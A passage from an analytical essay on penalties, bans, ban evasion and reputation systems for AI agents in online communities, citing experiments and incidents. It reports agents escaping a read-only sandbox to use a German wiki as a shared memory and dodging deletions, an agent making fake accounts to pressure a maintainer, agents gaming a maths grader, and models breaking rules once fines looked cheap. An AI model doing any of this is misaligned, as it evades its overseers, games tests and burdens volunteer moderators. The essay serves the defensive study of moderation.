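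A market simulation with a stronger model also gives little evidence that punishment helps. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) had 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3 trade goods for 200 rounds, each told to care only about its own total utility. An agent could cheat by taking a partner's goods and delivering nothing. The researchers scored each set of rules by the utility that honest agents accumulated. The score was 1,209 with conversation alone, 685 when agents could pay to punish each other, 852 when they could pay to file complaints, and 1,556 with a mediator that, if both sides used it, carried out the trade so that neither could cheat.

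Sixteen of the cheats could not have responded to any penalty, because the researchers had programmed them always to cheat. But when the first of them joined in round 51, punishment was already behind, with a score of 189 against 318 for conversation alone. Ng and Shen think agents left the burden of punishing to others. They ran each set of rules only once, so the exact ranking might change if the experiment were repeated, but the gap between prevention and punishment is large and agrees with the result from the town.

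Reputation does somewhat better. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games in which selfish play leaves everyone worse off, and told each model to maximise its own points. The table shows the share of the possible gain from full cooperation that the models achieved.

| Rules of the game | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| One round, no history | 7% |
| New partners each round, with each partner's record | 32% |
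| The same, plus the records of the partner's past partners | 23% |
| The same partner for many rounds | 59% |
| A mediator that can play on the agents' behalf | 70% |
| Binding contracts with payments | 80% |

A visible record helped, but much less than meeting the same partner again. Tewolde and colleagues' analysis of the moves suggests that this was because agents gained little from building a good reputation. The models refused to cooperate 80–100% of the time with partners that had just defected, so they did punish a bad record. But they were also less cooperative towards partners that had just cooperated than towards partners with no record.

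### What separates agents that respond

The town comes close to a controlled comparison of instructions, because all ten agents had the same model and rules, and the one whose profile asked for conflict committed most of the crimes. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) reports similar evidence from a purchasing experiment. Twelve models had to buy printer toner for a company, with instructions to keep costs down and a rule that large purchases must come from environmentally certified suppliers. Grok 4.1 Fast, the model used in the most violent town in the original simulation, obeyed the rule every time when it was given as a plain command, but only 60% of the time when it was told just that a regulation covered such purchases.

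Okamoto and colleagues also tested what happens when agents are told the fine for a breach. The cheapest certified supplier cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. Given a plain command with no mention of a penalty, ten of the twelve models always complied. The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400. Compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 100% to 48% for Gemma 4 31B, and by smaller amounts for five other models. The remaining five still complied every time.

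Okamoto and colleagues cite a well-known parallel in human behaviour. When a daycare centre started fining parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late, apparently because they saw lateness as something they could buy. Elinor Ostrom valued small first penalties because they show people that somebody noticed, but with some models, a small penalty may show the agent that breaking the rule has only minor consequences.

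A model can respond to a penalty and still break the rule. Gemini 3 Flash responded strongly to the fine by breaking the rule, while the five models that ignored the fine followed the rule. Okamoto and colleagues described fines but never imposed them, so they did not test whether paying a fine changes the next decision. A heavier threat may work better. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite a 2025 simulation, *Law in Silico*, in which agents committed fewer crimes in single decisions when they expected harsher punishment.

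Training must matter too, since models given identical instructions behave so differently, but it is hard to say which kind helps. The 2025 results suggested that training models to reason made them selfish, but Tewolde and colleagues found that newer models defected in single-round games whether or not they reasoned first. In the purchasing experiment, neither benchmark scores nor developers' accounts of their training predicted which models would comply. So a moderator who knows which model an agent runs on can't tell how it will respond to a penalty unless someone has tested that model in a similar setting.

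Some weaker models may not respond to the stakes at all. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. In one game, an agent could accept a share of 100 points or refuse and receive 40, so it should have refused anything below 40. Only the one model with reasoning training set its threshold at 40. In another game, swapping the order of the two options cut one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. A fine is unlikely to deter an agent whose choices depend that much on the order of its options.

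A penalty should be most likely to change an agent's behaviour when it obstructs the goal the agent was instructed to pursue. Anchor could still create conflict after losing Influence, but it could not have done so during a day without access to the other agents. Ng and Shen's market included a penalty that obstructed the goal. Offenders automatically received a warning, then three fines, then a three-round ban on producing and trading. For agents told only to maximise their own utility, every fine and lost round counted against that goal. Honest agents scored 1,288 under these penalties and 1,209 with conversation alone. Both conditions scored 318 before the programmed cheats arrived, so the difference may have come from suspending the cheats, which helps their neighbours even if the cheats learn nothing. To find out whether such a penalty corrects an agent, researchers would have to give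 the same agent one penalty that blocks its task and another that doesn't, then compare what it does afterwards, which none of these experiments did.

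## Account bans and return under new names

None of these experiments let an offender leave and come back under another name. That is an obvious thing to try on a real website, and volunteers were dealing with people who tried it long before AI agents arrived.

### What a ban acts on

To ban somebody, a moderator enters an account name or network address into the site's software, which then blocks anything that comes from it. Some commercial sites also ban devices or payment cards. A ban acts only on things the offender uses, so coming back takes only the effort and money needed to replace them. In the deterrence formula given earlier, K is that effort and money plus the standing the offender leaves behind.

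| What the ban acts on | What an agent's operator must do to return | Who else the ban may hit |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Register another, usually with a new email address | Anyone who shares the account |
| Network (IP) address | Run the agent from another server or connection | People who share the address or get it next |
| Device | Start the agent on a fresh virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) | Other users of the device, such as a family |
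| Payment method | Pay with a different card | Others who pay with the card, such as colleagues |

The first three cost very little to replace for an operator who already rents computing space, because cloud companies supply new machines and addresses within minutes. A payment card is harder to replace because banks normally check who their customers are. But Wikipedia and most open-source projects are free to join, so they have no card to ban.

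### How people evade bans

People who return after a ban usually do so with sockpuppets, accounts that hide the fact that one person runs them all. Wikipedia's volunteers record the most persistent cases in a long-term abuse list. One entry describes an editor who disrupted the biography of the inventor Nikola Tesla and came back with multiple sockpuppets and more than 200 IP addresses. *Long-term abuse/Full*, a longer version of the list, covers another editor, whom administrators blocked in October 2021. Over the next two years, the case reached 48 sockpuppet reports. Administrators blocked many accounts and addresses and closed several of the editor's favourite pages to new and unregistered users. The entry also includes a request that volunteers undo all of this editor's changes, even those that aren't obviously bad, to discourage further testing of what the community will allow.

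The list covers only people who wouldn't stop, so it shows how volunteers deal with persistent editors but not how many blocked users simply leave. Volunteers recognise a returning editor by habits, such as the same pages, grudges and phrases, and they block the new account sooner than the last one. The volunteers may never change the editor's mind, but the editor can't keep editing without sleep and may eventually lose interest.

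This work falls on a shrinking group of people. Ryan McGrady, a social media researcher and longtime Wikipedia volunteer, analysed two decades of the site's moderation records. According to Techdirt's *What 20 Million Bans Reveal About The Stress On Wikipedia’s Volunteers* (2026), which republished his summary, the English-language edition has had a fairly steady total of about 40,000 contributors since 2010, while the number of administrators has fallen from almost 1,800 in 2011 to just over 800, some of them inactive. That is one administrator for every 50 contributors, compared with one for about every 22 in 2011. The community elects its administrators, so it can't just hire more.

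Twenty million blocks in two decades is roughly 2,700 a day. The number of offenders must be smaller, because one determined evader can account for hundreds of blocks. McGrady found changes in moderation that seem to put article quality first and make it harder for Wikipedia to recruit and keep new volunteers. He also mentions a recent influx of poor text written by language models.

### What changes when agents return

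The time an offender needs to come back makes a large difference to what a ban achieves. Suppose that an offender makes *r* bad posts an hour, that moderators ban each account *d* hours after it starts posting, and that the offender then needs *s* hours to set up the next one. With *n* offenders doing this in parallel, the community gets on average

*n* × *r* × *d* / (*d* + *s*)

bad posts an hour. Without bans it would get *n* × *r*, so bans reduce the harm to a fraction *d* / (*d* + *s*) of what it would otherwise be. If moderators need an hour to catch each account and a person takes a day to return, the fraction is 1/25, and bans prevent 96% of the bad posts. If an agent returns within a minute, bans prevent less than 2%.

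Agents can make every term worse for the community. They post faster than people, which raises *r*, and where a site's sign-up process allows it, they can register new accounts faster, which lowers *s*. An operator can launch many copies, which raises *n*. Software also isn't slowed by boredom, which may make a person take longer to return after each successive ban.

Agents may also raise *d*, because the habits that identify a returning person are less informative for agents. Most prominent agents run on the same three families of models, so two accounts that write alike may belong to unrelated operators. An operator can also give each copy a different manner by changing a few lines of its instructions. An agent's task determines which pages it visits, so it may not keep returning to the same biography. It is unclear how often these differences already prevent volunteers from recognizing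 a returning agent. Volunteers can still look for shared addresses, accounts that all appeared on the same day, or posting at a speed no person could manage.

In the model, everyone comes back, which is too pessimistic. A ban holds against an agent until the agent or its operator makes a new account, and an operator who has lost interest won't make one. But some agents create accounts themselves. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute, describes a July 2026 test in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The law firm Steptoe reports that in separate runs of the institute's testing, most of them with the same model, agents used a public GitHub repository as a message board for later agents.

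### The DseWiki case

The largest known case involves DseWiki, a German-language wiki for software developers that Helmut Leitner hosts from Graz, Austria. It had been open to all for 25 years but had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

In *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published on 4 September 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen reconstructed what happened on DseWiki between May and July. OpenAI had given agents a web research task and meant them to have read-only access to the internet, but they got around that limit and used DseWiki to help one another with the task. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), the researchers had only the posts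 to work from, so they had to guess at some of what the agents did. They also had to guess that the agents were OpenAI's, which the company later confirmed.

Press reports give different totals because they count different things. The figure of about 18,000 posts covers six wikis from 11 May to 2 July, according to *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen* (Cornelißen, 2026). The researchers' released data contains 14,666 edits, 13,403 of them on DseWiki, while news reports put DseWiki's total between 15,000 and 17,000. The end dates differ because the activity stopped twice. According to the timeline in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026), which is based on the report, posting fell to zero on 22 June, and a final burst on a different topic followed on 1 and 2 July.

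The agents began leaving lists of links on DseWiki on 24 May. A human moderator noticed on 2 June and started cleaning up. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. The moderator deleted at most about 100 pages a day by hand, while the agents created about 400. Agents also replaced the front page with lists of links nine times, and each time somebody restored it. By the end the agents had created about 4,580 pages, compared with the 2,640 that the wiki's human authors had produced since 2001.

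On 19 June, agents noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. They began making backup copies with names starting with "ZZZ", which the moderator would reach last. One agent posted a notice about the deletions that named a backup to try if the page vanished.

#### A memory outside the agents

The wiki was useful to the agents because OpenAI gave them little time to answer and reused the same questions for later groups. They had to look up figures such as wages in US census data, in rounds whose time limits shrank from 65 seconds to 13. An agent that found an answer could post it for later agents to copy instead of searching. On 16 June, for example, one agent recorded the figure for Nevada and noted its 17-second deadline. About twenty minutes later, by Cornelißen's account, another agent with a different name reported that it had given the same figure "instantly".

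Neither agent needed its own memory store for this because the wiki served as one, even across instances that may have existed for only a few minutes and never ran at the same time. A community may therefore be wrong to assume that agents forget everything when their operator gave them no lasting memory, if those agents can read and write on a public page.

The notice about the backups shows that agents can also pass on information about enforcement, since an instance that had never lost a page could read the warning and act on it. Information about the penalty reached later decisions, which is one of the conditions for correction, but it changed only where the agents put their notes. Deletion gave them no reason to stop, because their task still rewarded quick answers. They kept the lesson that helped with the task, much as Okamoto and colleagues' buyers treated a small fine as a price.

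Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the agents settled on this wiki. Willison suggests they may have been in training at the time, and that training built knowledge of the wiki into the model's weights. If that is right, a fresh instance with a new name and no notes could still have found the wiki. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Willison wrote.

#### Whether bans would have helped

By Ars Technica's count, the agents signed their posts with about 3,700 different names, or roughly one for every five posts. To ban them all, a moderator would have had to ban almost 90 names a day for six weeks, and most bans would have come after the name had served its purpose. The Wikipedia editor, by comparison, had only 48 sockpuppet reports, though a single report can cover several accounts.

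The moderator fought the agents by deleting pages, and many of the new names probably came from new instances that had no reason to reuse an old one, so it would be misleading to call all of this ban evasion. Some agents did discuss impersonating the site's moderators, but about half of the names suggested a link to OpenAI, including "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26". The moderator could therefore have connected many of the accounts at a glance, but the agents could still have kept creating new names.

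Blocking IP addresses might have worked better than banning accounts. Willison infers that all of the agents' web traffic passed through a relay that OpenAI controlled. If so, their edits may have come from a fairly small set of addresses, and blocking those could have kept out every instance at once, under any account name. According to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*, some of the agents' messages discussed Tor, a network that conceals a user's address, so they might have found a way around the block. Blocking the relay's addresses also would not have stopped an agent like MJ Rathbun if it ran on a home computer.

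Two other measures ended the affair. The activity plummeted a day after OpenAI learned of it, most likely because the company stepped in. Then, on 4 September, Leitner announced that editing DseWiki would require a password-protected account, which he would provide on request. This requirement protects only his own site, whereas OpenAI could stop every instance at once because it was the operator as well as the developer.

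Other sites had to deal with the agents on their own. *OpenAIs Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that within a week, independent researchers had found traces of the same agents on more than 20 other websites, including several universities' link-shortening services and RubyGems, a directory of software packages. Fortune (2026) quotes Slade Byrd saying that the agents "tried a variety of venues" and that the new findings pointed to activity before and after the period in the original report. An agent that loses access to one message board can try another site, whose moderators know nothing about the first.

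### Bans as containment

Cornelißen also reports that Reuters described the agents' behaviour on these sites as in some respects "closer to spam" than to hacking. The comparison supports bans, because people find spam filters useful even though the filters don't reform spammers. In the formula above, even a ban that doesn't keep an agent out for long still delays it by the time *s*. A community can also change the other terms by limiting how fast a newcomer may post or by detecting bad accounts sooner.

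Speed matters most when agents copy from one another. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 mathematical problems. The agents were told not to cheat and warned that any attempt would be rejected with zero credit. After about an hour, they had honestly solved 37 problems. Then one found a flaw in the automatic grader. The software published every successful submission in a shared library, so other agents could copy the method. Within 27 minutes, the grader had accepted false solutions to the other 34 problems.

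Only 14% of the agents cheated. Another 24% refused and raised the alarm, but they couldn't remove a fraudulent proof or sanction the agent that submitted it. Some agents saw fraudulent proofs enter the library and concluded that the threat in their instructions was a bluff. Suspending the first cheat and withdrawing its proof might have kept the trick from spreading and shown the others that the threat was real, although the researchers didn't test this. Moderators would have had to act hours sooner than a volunteer who checks a site every evening.

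#### Sanctions that don't depend on memory

In *Deliberative Curation*, Johnson (2026) designs a set of penalties for this sort of containment in a knowledge base that agents write and review together. Because an agent may not remember a sanction, the system records it under the agent's login key and enforces it whether or not the agent knows about it.

Penalties escalate from a warning to a rate limit, then a loss of privileges, and finally a ban. Breaches are weighted by severity, from low for bad content to high for coordinated manipulation or abuse of the system. Agents and operators can look up their current status and the rules at any time, and Johnson does not accept ignorance of either as a defence. At the higher penalty levels, the system also notifies the operator, who can pause the agent and fix it.

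Escalating sanctions let agents that keep a memory, and operators who pay attention, see what will happen next, and they may change course. For everyone else, the sanctions serve to contain the harm. A rate limit makes each harmful act take longer, which matters because an agent can otherwise produce contributions with almost no effort. A suspension removes the means of doing harm.

Johnson treats a broken agent differently from a hostile one. An agent that submits duplicates or votes at random probably has a software fault, so it goes into quarantine, where its votes carry less weight and its contributions wait in a low-priority queue for review. Quarantine doesn't count as an offence, but an agent that nobody repairs within a time limit moves to the ordinary ladder of sanctions. The system treats random errors as a sign of a fault, and a consistent bias that tracks the quality of the material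 as a sign of bad intent.

That test would probably have worked poorly on DseWiki. The agents' posts were orderly and purposeful, but had nothing to do with the quality of the wiki's articles, because the agents were using the site as a message board. Quarantine itself might have worked well, though. If other visitors could not have read new pages until a reviewer approved them, the agents could not have used the site this way. Quarantine removes the benefit of the breach instead of adding a penalty, so it doesn't depend on the agent's memory. Refusing the worst acts in advance had a similar advantage in the simulated town.

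A rate limit of ten edits a day per name would have stopped very little on DseWiki, because each name made only about five posts in total. A shared limit on all new names would have been far more effective. The agents made nearly 2,000 edits a day at their peak, so a limit of 20 a day for the whole site would have blocked about 99% of them. It would hardly have affected the wiki's human editors, who had made about that many edits in ten years. On Wikipedia, a similar limit would shut out thousands of genuine newcomers.

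There is no evidence yet on how well Johnson's sanctions work. In a simulation with 100 agents, the full protocol decided what to accept with a precision of 0.826 under moderate adversity, compared with 0.791 for a simple majority vote. But Johnson acknowledges that the simulation never triggered the graduated sanctions. A ban in this system applies to a key, and an operator may be able to get another. The main protection against this is to limit newcomers, who have the lowest voting weight, can't review others' work, and submit their contributions to a queue for extra scrutiny.

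### Who pays for enforcement

Containment has to continue for as long as the agents remain active, and volunteers do most of the work. DseWiki's moderator spent part of every evening for six weeks deleting pages one by one, a total of tens of hours according to Business Today (2026). The clean-up continued for five weeks after the main activity had stopped. Deleting 4,580 pages at 100 a day takes 46 days, which is about how long the clean-up lasted. The agents had created most of the pages in far less time, and the only visible consequences for OpenAI were some embarrassment and an acknowledgement that it had not disclosed the incident.

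Automatic detection would save much of this labour, but it would block some people by mistake. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of English Wikipedia's contributors as agents, it would block about 400 people, half the number of administrators available to hear their appeals. The appeals would be hard to judge because an agent can promise good behaviour as convincingly as a person can. People who write stiffly, or who use a language model to correct their writing in a second language, may find it harder than an agent does to sound human.

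Wider measures harm more people, but harm each of them less. Blocking a shared address also blocks other people who use it, and closing a page to new accounts turns away all newcomers. Whether such measures are worthwhile depends on the community. A password on DseWiki probably does its readers little harm, because so few of them were writing. The same measure would harm Wikipedia much more, because its administrators come from its volunteers, and McGrady's findings suggest that it is already getting worse at recruiting them.

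## Reputation when a new identity is cheap

Most communities trust newcomers less than established members, with good reason, because a newcomer may be a returning offender. Closing a wiki to new accounts is an extreme form of this caution. Whitewashing means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. In a Sybil attack, one party creates many identities to gain influence or distort ratings. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) adds oscillation, in which somebody builds a good reputation, exploits it, and may then repeat the process. By 2002, researchers had a fairly clear idea of what a community can do about these tricks.

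### Why newcomers pay their dues

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, model a community as an endless game. In each period, the players pair off at random and each chooses to cooperate or defect. Two cooperators get 1 point each and two defectors get nothing. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player loses 1. At the end of each period, new players permanently replace a share α of the existing ones. Everyone can look up what each name has done, but not who is using it.

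Cooperation is easy to sustain when names are permanent. Players cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rules last time, and defect against anyone who didn't. A cheat gains 1 point now and loses 2 in the next period, so a player who is likely to stay does better by cooperating. This no longer works if players can change names freely, because a cheat can return as a newcomer and everybody will cooperate again.

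Friedman and Resnick's remedy is to make newcomers "pay their dues". When a newcomer meets an established player, the newcomer cooperates and the established player sometimes defects. A player who cheats and returns under a new name then does worse in the next period, by 2 points against an established player (−1 instead of 1) and by 1 point against another newcomer (1 instead of the 2 it could have had by collecting dues). Since newcomers make up a share α of the players, the average loss is 2(1 − α) + α, or 2 − α. The cheat suffers this loss only if it is still in the game, which has probability 1 − α. If established players collect dues in a share *p* of periods, cheating stops paying when

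*p* × (1 − α) × (2 − α) ≥ 1.

Each time a player pays dues, the pair gets 1 point in total instead of 2. With *p* as low as the inequality allows, the total loss is α/(2 − α) of what full cooperation would yield. That is about 5% if a tenth of the players leave each period and 14% if a quarter do. Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2004) similarly found that penalising all newcomers does significant damage only when turnover is high. Agents could greatly raise turnover, as they did on DseWiki, and genuine newcomers would bear part of the loss.

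Friedman and Resnick also proved that, in a large community where players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does much better than always demanding dues from newcomers. For example, players could all stop cooperating forever after the first defection. In theory this threat deters everyone, but one mistake or one malicious player would permanently end cooperation. A gentler rule would demand dues only after a period in which somebody misbehaved, but in a large community that happens in nearly every period, so newcomers would still nearly always owe dues.

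The theory has some experimental support. Wibral (2015), in *Identity changes and the efficiency of reputation systems*, compared two markets that differed only in whether sellers could erase their ratings and start again. Buyers trusted sellers less in the market where ratings could be erased, and the sellers there were in fact less trustworthy. Buyers were especially wary of new sellers.

Dues do the least harm when established members benefit from them, as when a new seller on eBay accepts a lower price. Limiting newcomers to small things for a period wastes more. By that reasoning, an open-source project should ask newcomers for useful chores instead of making them wait. But dues deter only if they are a burden to the newcomer, and a chore that takes a person an afternoon may take an agent's operator very little time or money. If a maintainer has to check the result, the maintainer may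 even bear more of the burden than the newcomer.

### Fees and once-in-a-lifetime identifiers

A community could charge an entry fee instead. Friedman and Resnick object that people value money differently. In their example, wealthy players care about money a hundredth as much as poor ones do, and a tenth of the players leave each period. A fee would have to exceed 100 points to stop wealthy players from cheating and paying to re-enter, but a poor player's entire stay is worth only about 10. Similarly, a fee for AI agents could keep out a student with one agent but have little effect on a company with thousands.

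"The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" favors "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. An intermediary issues each person at most one identifier for each "arena", such as a group of related forums. People may still use ordinary names, but others treat these with suspicion, so using the once-in-a-lifetime identifier amounts to a promise not to come back as someone else.

The intermediary doesn't need to know who uses which identifier. Friedman and Resnick explain the cryptography with an envelope and carbon paper. A player writes a new pseudonym on a sheet, seals it in an envelope with the carbon paper and signs the outside with their real name. The intermediary checks that this person has never had an identifier for the arena, then signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the sheet, which the player can take out and show to the community. An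 intermediary that watches for new pseudonyms might still match one to a recent request, so players should wait a random time before using theirs.

Using one identity across many activities makes a bad record follow its owner further, but it also links activities that people may want to keep apart, such as a support group for alcoholics and an auction account. Ford and Strauss (2008) blame most failures of accountability online on disposable identities rather than on anonymity itself. They propose "pseudonym parties", in-person events where each attendee gets one online persona.

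For AI agents, the limit would have to be one identifier per operator, because if every instance could claim its own, identifiers would be as easy to replace as email addresses. An operator could still borrow other people's identifiers. Friedman and Resnick expected most people to be very reluctant to lend theirs, which seems plausible if the borrower's misconduct would stay on the lender's record for life.

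### Why communities struggle to count their members

An intermediary that checks everyone's identity is a lot to ask of a volunteer project, but Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that members of a large network generally can't detect duplicate identities themselves.

Douceur considers computers that know one another only through messages. A computer can test a stranger by setting a task that uses up most of an ordinary machine's capacity, such as a hard puzzle with a time limit. If two identities solve their puzzles at the same time, they probably belong to different machines. But an attacker with ten times the capacity of the weakest honest participant can pass as ten participants. If the tests happen at different times, the attacker can reuse one machine to pass as any number. Vouching by existing members doesn't help much either, because if *k* vouchers are enough, an attacker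 with *k* accepted identities can vouch for as many more as it likes.

Without a central authority, a network can prevent Sybil attacks only if all participants have nearly equal resources, all identities are tested at the same time by every participant, and the number of identities that must vouch for a new one exceeds the number of faulty participants. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic for large systems. They seem even less realistic for AI agents, since operators can rent as much computing power as they can pay for.

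Douceur's result assumes that no trusted authority exists. He counts the bodies that allocate internet addresses as authorities, so a wiki that blocks IP addresses already relies on one. A community can also tolerate a few duplicates. But *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gives no method for ensuring that an authority issues only one identity to each participant. In practice, somebody has to check by hand or in person, which is slow and can be expensive.

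Vouching fails in this way when agents rate one another. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that registers many identities, which build clean histories and endorse one another so that the agent looks like a widely used service. This is cheap on existing blockchain registries of agents. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues put the median cost of faking or ruining a reputation at 0.3 to 5.5 cents and flagged 59–91% of reviewers as Sybils.

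Letting each member start from the accounts they already trust partly solves this problem. Traupman describes a proof that any system that shows everyone the same reputation scores is, in theory, open to Sybil attacks. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by rating sellers separately for each buyer. Trust passes from the buyer to sellers it has paid, then to those sellers' other customers, and then to new sellers those customers have paid. Fake customers who pay only one another are outside this chain, so to join it an attacker has to spend real money at sellers the buyer already uses.

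Ramji and colleagues tested this on 66 million payments by agents. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20% of what those buyers spent, compared with 0.9% under a standard rule that counts shared customers. A wiki has no payments to trace, but it could give more weight to an account if editors with a long record have reviewed its work. Genuine newcomers would still start with no rating, so they would still be trusted less until they had built a record.

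### How long a newcomer should wait

An example shows how large the dues must be. Suppose customers entrust an agent with $1,000 each period. The agent earns a 5% fee ($50) if it is honest, but it can instead steal 50% ($500), so stealing immediately gains it $450 more than honesty. Money that arrives a period later counts for 95% as much.

After the theft, the agent drops its name. If nobody gives business to a new identity for *T* periods, the agent loses the fees it would have earned in that time, which are worth

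50 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95^*T*) = 950 × (1 − 0.95^*T*).

The agent could also be required to deposit a stake, which is money it forfeits ("slashing") if someone proves misconduct. A stake of 250, or 25% of the business, cuts the gain from theft to 200.

| Periods without business | Value of the lost fees | Deters theft without a stake (gain 450)? | Deters theft with a 25% stake (gain 200)? |
|---|---|---|---|
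| 4 | 176 | No | No |
| 5 | 215 | No | Yes |
| 12 | 437 | No | Yes |
| 13 | 462 | Yes | Yes |
| Forever | 950 | Yes | Yes |

The same waits deter an agent that plans to steal repeatedly. Honest work forever is worth 1,000 in today's money. Without a stake, an agent that keeps stealing after each 5-period wait makes about 1,887, but with 13-period waits it makes 976, slightly less than an honest agent.

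The table leaves out the cost of tying up the stake. If that cost is 2% a period, an honest agent keeps 45 of its 50 and so has less to lose. The wait with a stake then rises from 5 periods to 6. The assumption that somebody notices every theft matters much more. If victims notice only half, the wait without a stake has to be 58 periods instead of 13. If they notice fewer than about 47%, no wait is long enough.

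#### Spare identities

An operator can get around the wait by registering identities in advance. If a new identity only has to exist for 13 periods before customers trust it, the operator can register a spare today. When the agent steals 13 periods later, it moves to the spare and loses no fees. An operator who registered one new identity every period could eventually steal every period, which would be worth 10,000, ten times as much as honest work. A stake of 25% wouldn't prevent this, because each theft would still gain 200. The stake would have to be at least 45% to cancel the whole gain.

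One operator can prepare any number of identities if each needs attention only occasionally, as in Douceur's point about tests at different times. A community can make spare identities harder to prepare by counting work instead of time. An operator who wants ten spares must then do enough work for all ten. If each spare has to serve real customers, it may already be earning its own fees, so it can't replace the income of the identity that stole. But agents can easily do a lot of work, and spares can pose as one another's customers unless the community checks where the praise comes from.

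### When a good reputation tempts

Customers usually come to trust an agent gradually. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) describes reputation with two numbers between 0 and 1. The level, *F*, measures how good the ratings are, and the maturity, *M*, measures how much evidence supports them. An agent with three perfect reviews has a high *F* and a low *M*. Raising either number attracts more business, and in the numerical part of the paper the volume of business, *v*, is the square root of *F* × *M*.

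In each period, the agent chooses between honest work and theft. Honest work earns a fee *f* on each unit of business, minus the costs of doing the job well and of tying up the stake. Theft earns

(θ − κ) × *v* − *R*,

where θ is the share of the business that the agent can steal, κ is the stake as a share of the business, and *R* is a fixed cost of getting back into the market.

#### Keeping or replacing the name

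Gatta and colleagues compare two consequences of theft. In one, the agent keeps its name, so the bad rating lowers *F* but the long record behind it survives. In the other, the agent has to start again with a new name, and both numbers drop almost to zero. They prove that if the value of each future reputation is the same in both cases, theft is generally more attractive to an established agent that keeps its name. When they let those values adjust, theft was still generally worthwhile in more situations if the agent kept its name.

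This follows from their settings. If a new rating has a weight of 10%, one theft lowers *F* by a tenth and business by only about 5%, whereas a new identity starts with 1% of the maximum business.

Whitewashing is a problem because an offender can keep a damaged name or drop it, whichever leaves it better off. A community therefore needs to stop offenders from escaping the consequences either way. It should make newcomers start with little trust, and it shouldn't average a serious offence into a long record as if it were a minor lapse. An account with 500 good edits and one malicious change has a success rate of 99.8%, which is a poor guide to whether anyone should trust it.

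#### The size of the stake

Gatta and colleagues also work out how large a stake must be to remove the immediate gain from theft. If *a* is the cost per period of tying up one unit of stake, the threshold is

κ = (θ − *f* − *R*/*v*ₘₐₓ) / (1 − *a*).

The worked example has θ = 0.5, *f* = 0.05 and no other costs, so the threshold is 45%, the same stake that defeats spare identities. The paper's own baseline (θ = 0.7, *f* = 0.06, *R* = 0.05 and a maximum volume of 1) requires at least 59%. Few honest businesses would want to lock up so much. The threshold leaves out future income, so a smaller stake can be enough if the agent has such income to lose. It also leaves out the effort a thief saves by not doing the job.

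#### Discipline and temptation

A better reputation brings more business, so the agent has more future fees to lose but also more money to steal today. Gatta and colleagues find a simple rule for which effect is stronger when reputations change very slowly and there is no stake. Let β be the weight that the agent gives to income one period later. Temptation grows with reputation if

θ > *f* / (1 − β).

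The right-hand side is the value of all present and future fees on one unit of business. In the worked example it is 0.05/0.05, or 1, which is more than the 0.5 that the agent could steal, so a better reputation makes the agent more reliable. If β fell below 0.9, the right-hand side would be less than 0.5, and a better reputation would make theft more tempting. At β = 0.85, for example, next period's income counts for only 85% as much as this period's, and the right-hand side is 0.33.

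In one set of numerical results, with β = 0.9 and no stake, theft paid only for the agents with the best-established reputations, which could surprise a community that relaxes its checks as an account's record grows. With the paper's baseline values, the formula puts the dividing line between agents for whom theft pays and those for whom it doesn't at about 45% of the maximum business. Large enough stakes made theft unprofitable for everyone. The simple rule fitted the full model closely when each period changed a reputation by 0.1%, but became unreliable as that rate rose to 10% and 20%.

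A larger stake also gives honest agents less reason to attract business by doing good work, because each unit of business becomes less profitable. Gatta and colleagues therefore advise using the smallest stake that prevents theft. They didn't test any of this on real agents, and their model leaves out luck and mistakes, so the exact percentages matter less than the direction of the effects.

Another option is to cap the amount anyone entrusts to an agent. *AgentValve* (2026) warns that a buyer who turns a reputation score directly into a payment decision may risk any amount, because the score sets no upper limit. In the worked example, a cap of 500 would halve both the fees and the possible theft, so the agent would be just as tempted to steal, but its customers would lose half as much if it did.

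### Who has future income to lose

These calculations apply only if whoever decides whether to cheat cares about later income. An agent may care if it has a lasting account, a memory store that includes its record, and a goal that covers many jobs, such as maximising a year's earnings. Even then, the experiments described earlier suggest that it may not respond to a penalty as the formula predicts. For an instance that exists to finish one job, β is effectively 0. No wait would deter it, and it would gain the full 450 from stealing if theft served its task.

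An agent may also change so much that its record no longer describes it. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) notes that classic reputation systems assume fairly stable identities and don't directly deal with agents whose code changes. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from several companies under one name, so a good record earned with one model could have misled people about the next.

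The record can still give the operator a reason to prevent misconduct, because the operator loses the same fees whichever model is running. A company that sells an agent's services probably fits the theory best. It wants income next year, it puts up the stake, and it can rewrite the agent's instructions. But it doesn't choose each of the agent's acts, and it will fail to foresee some misconduct.

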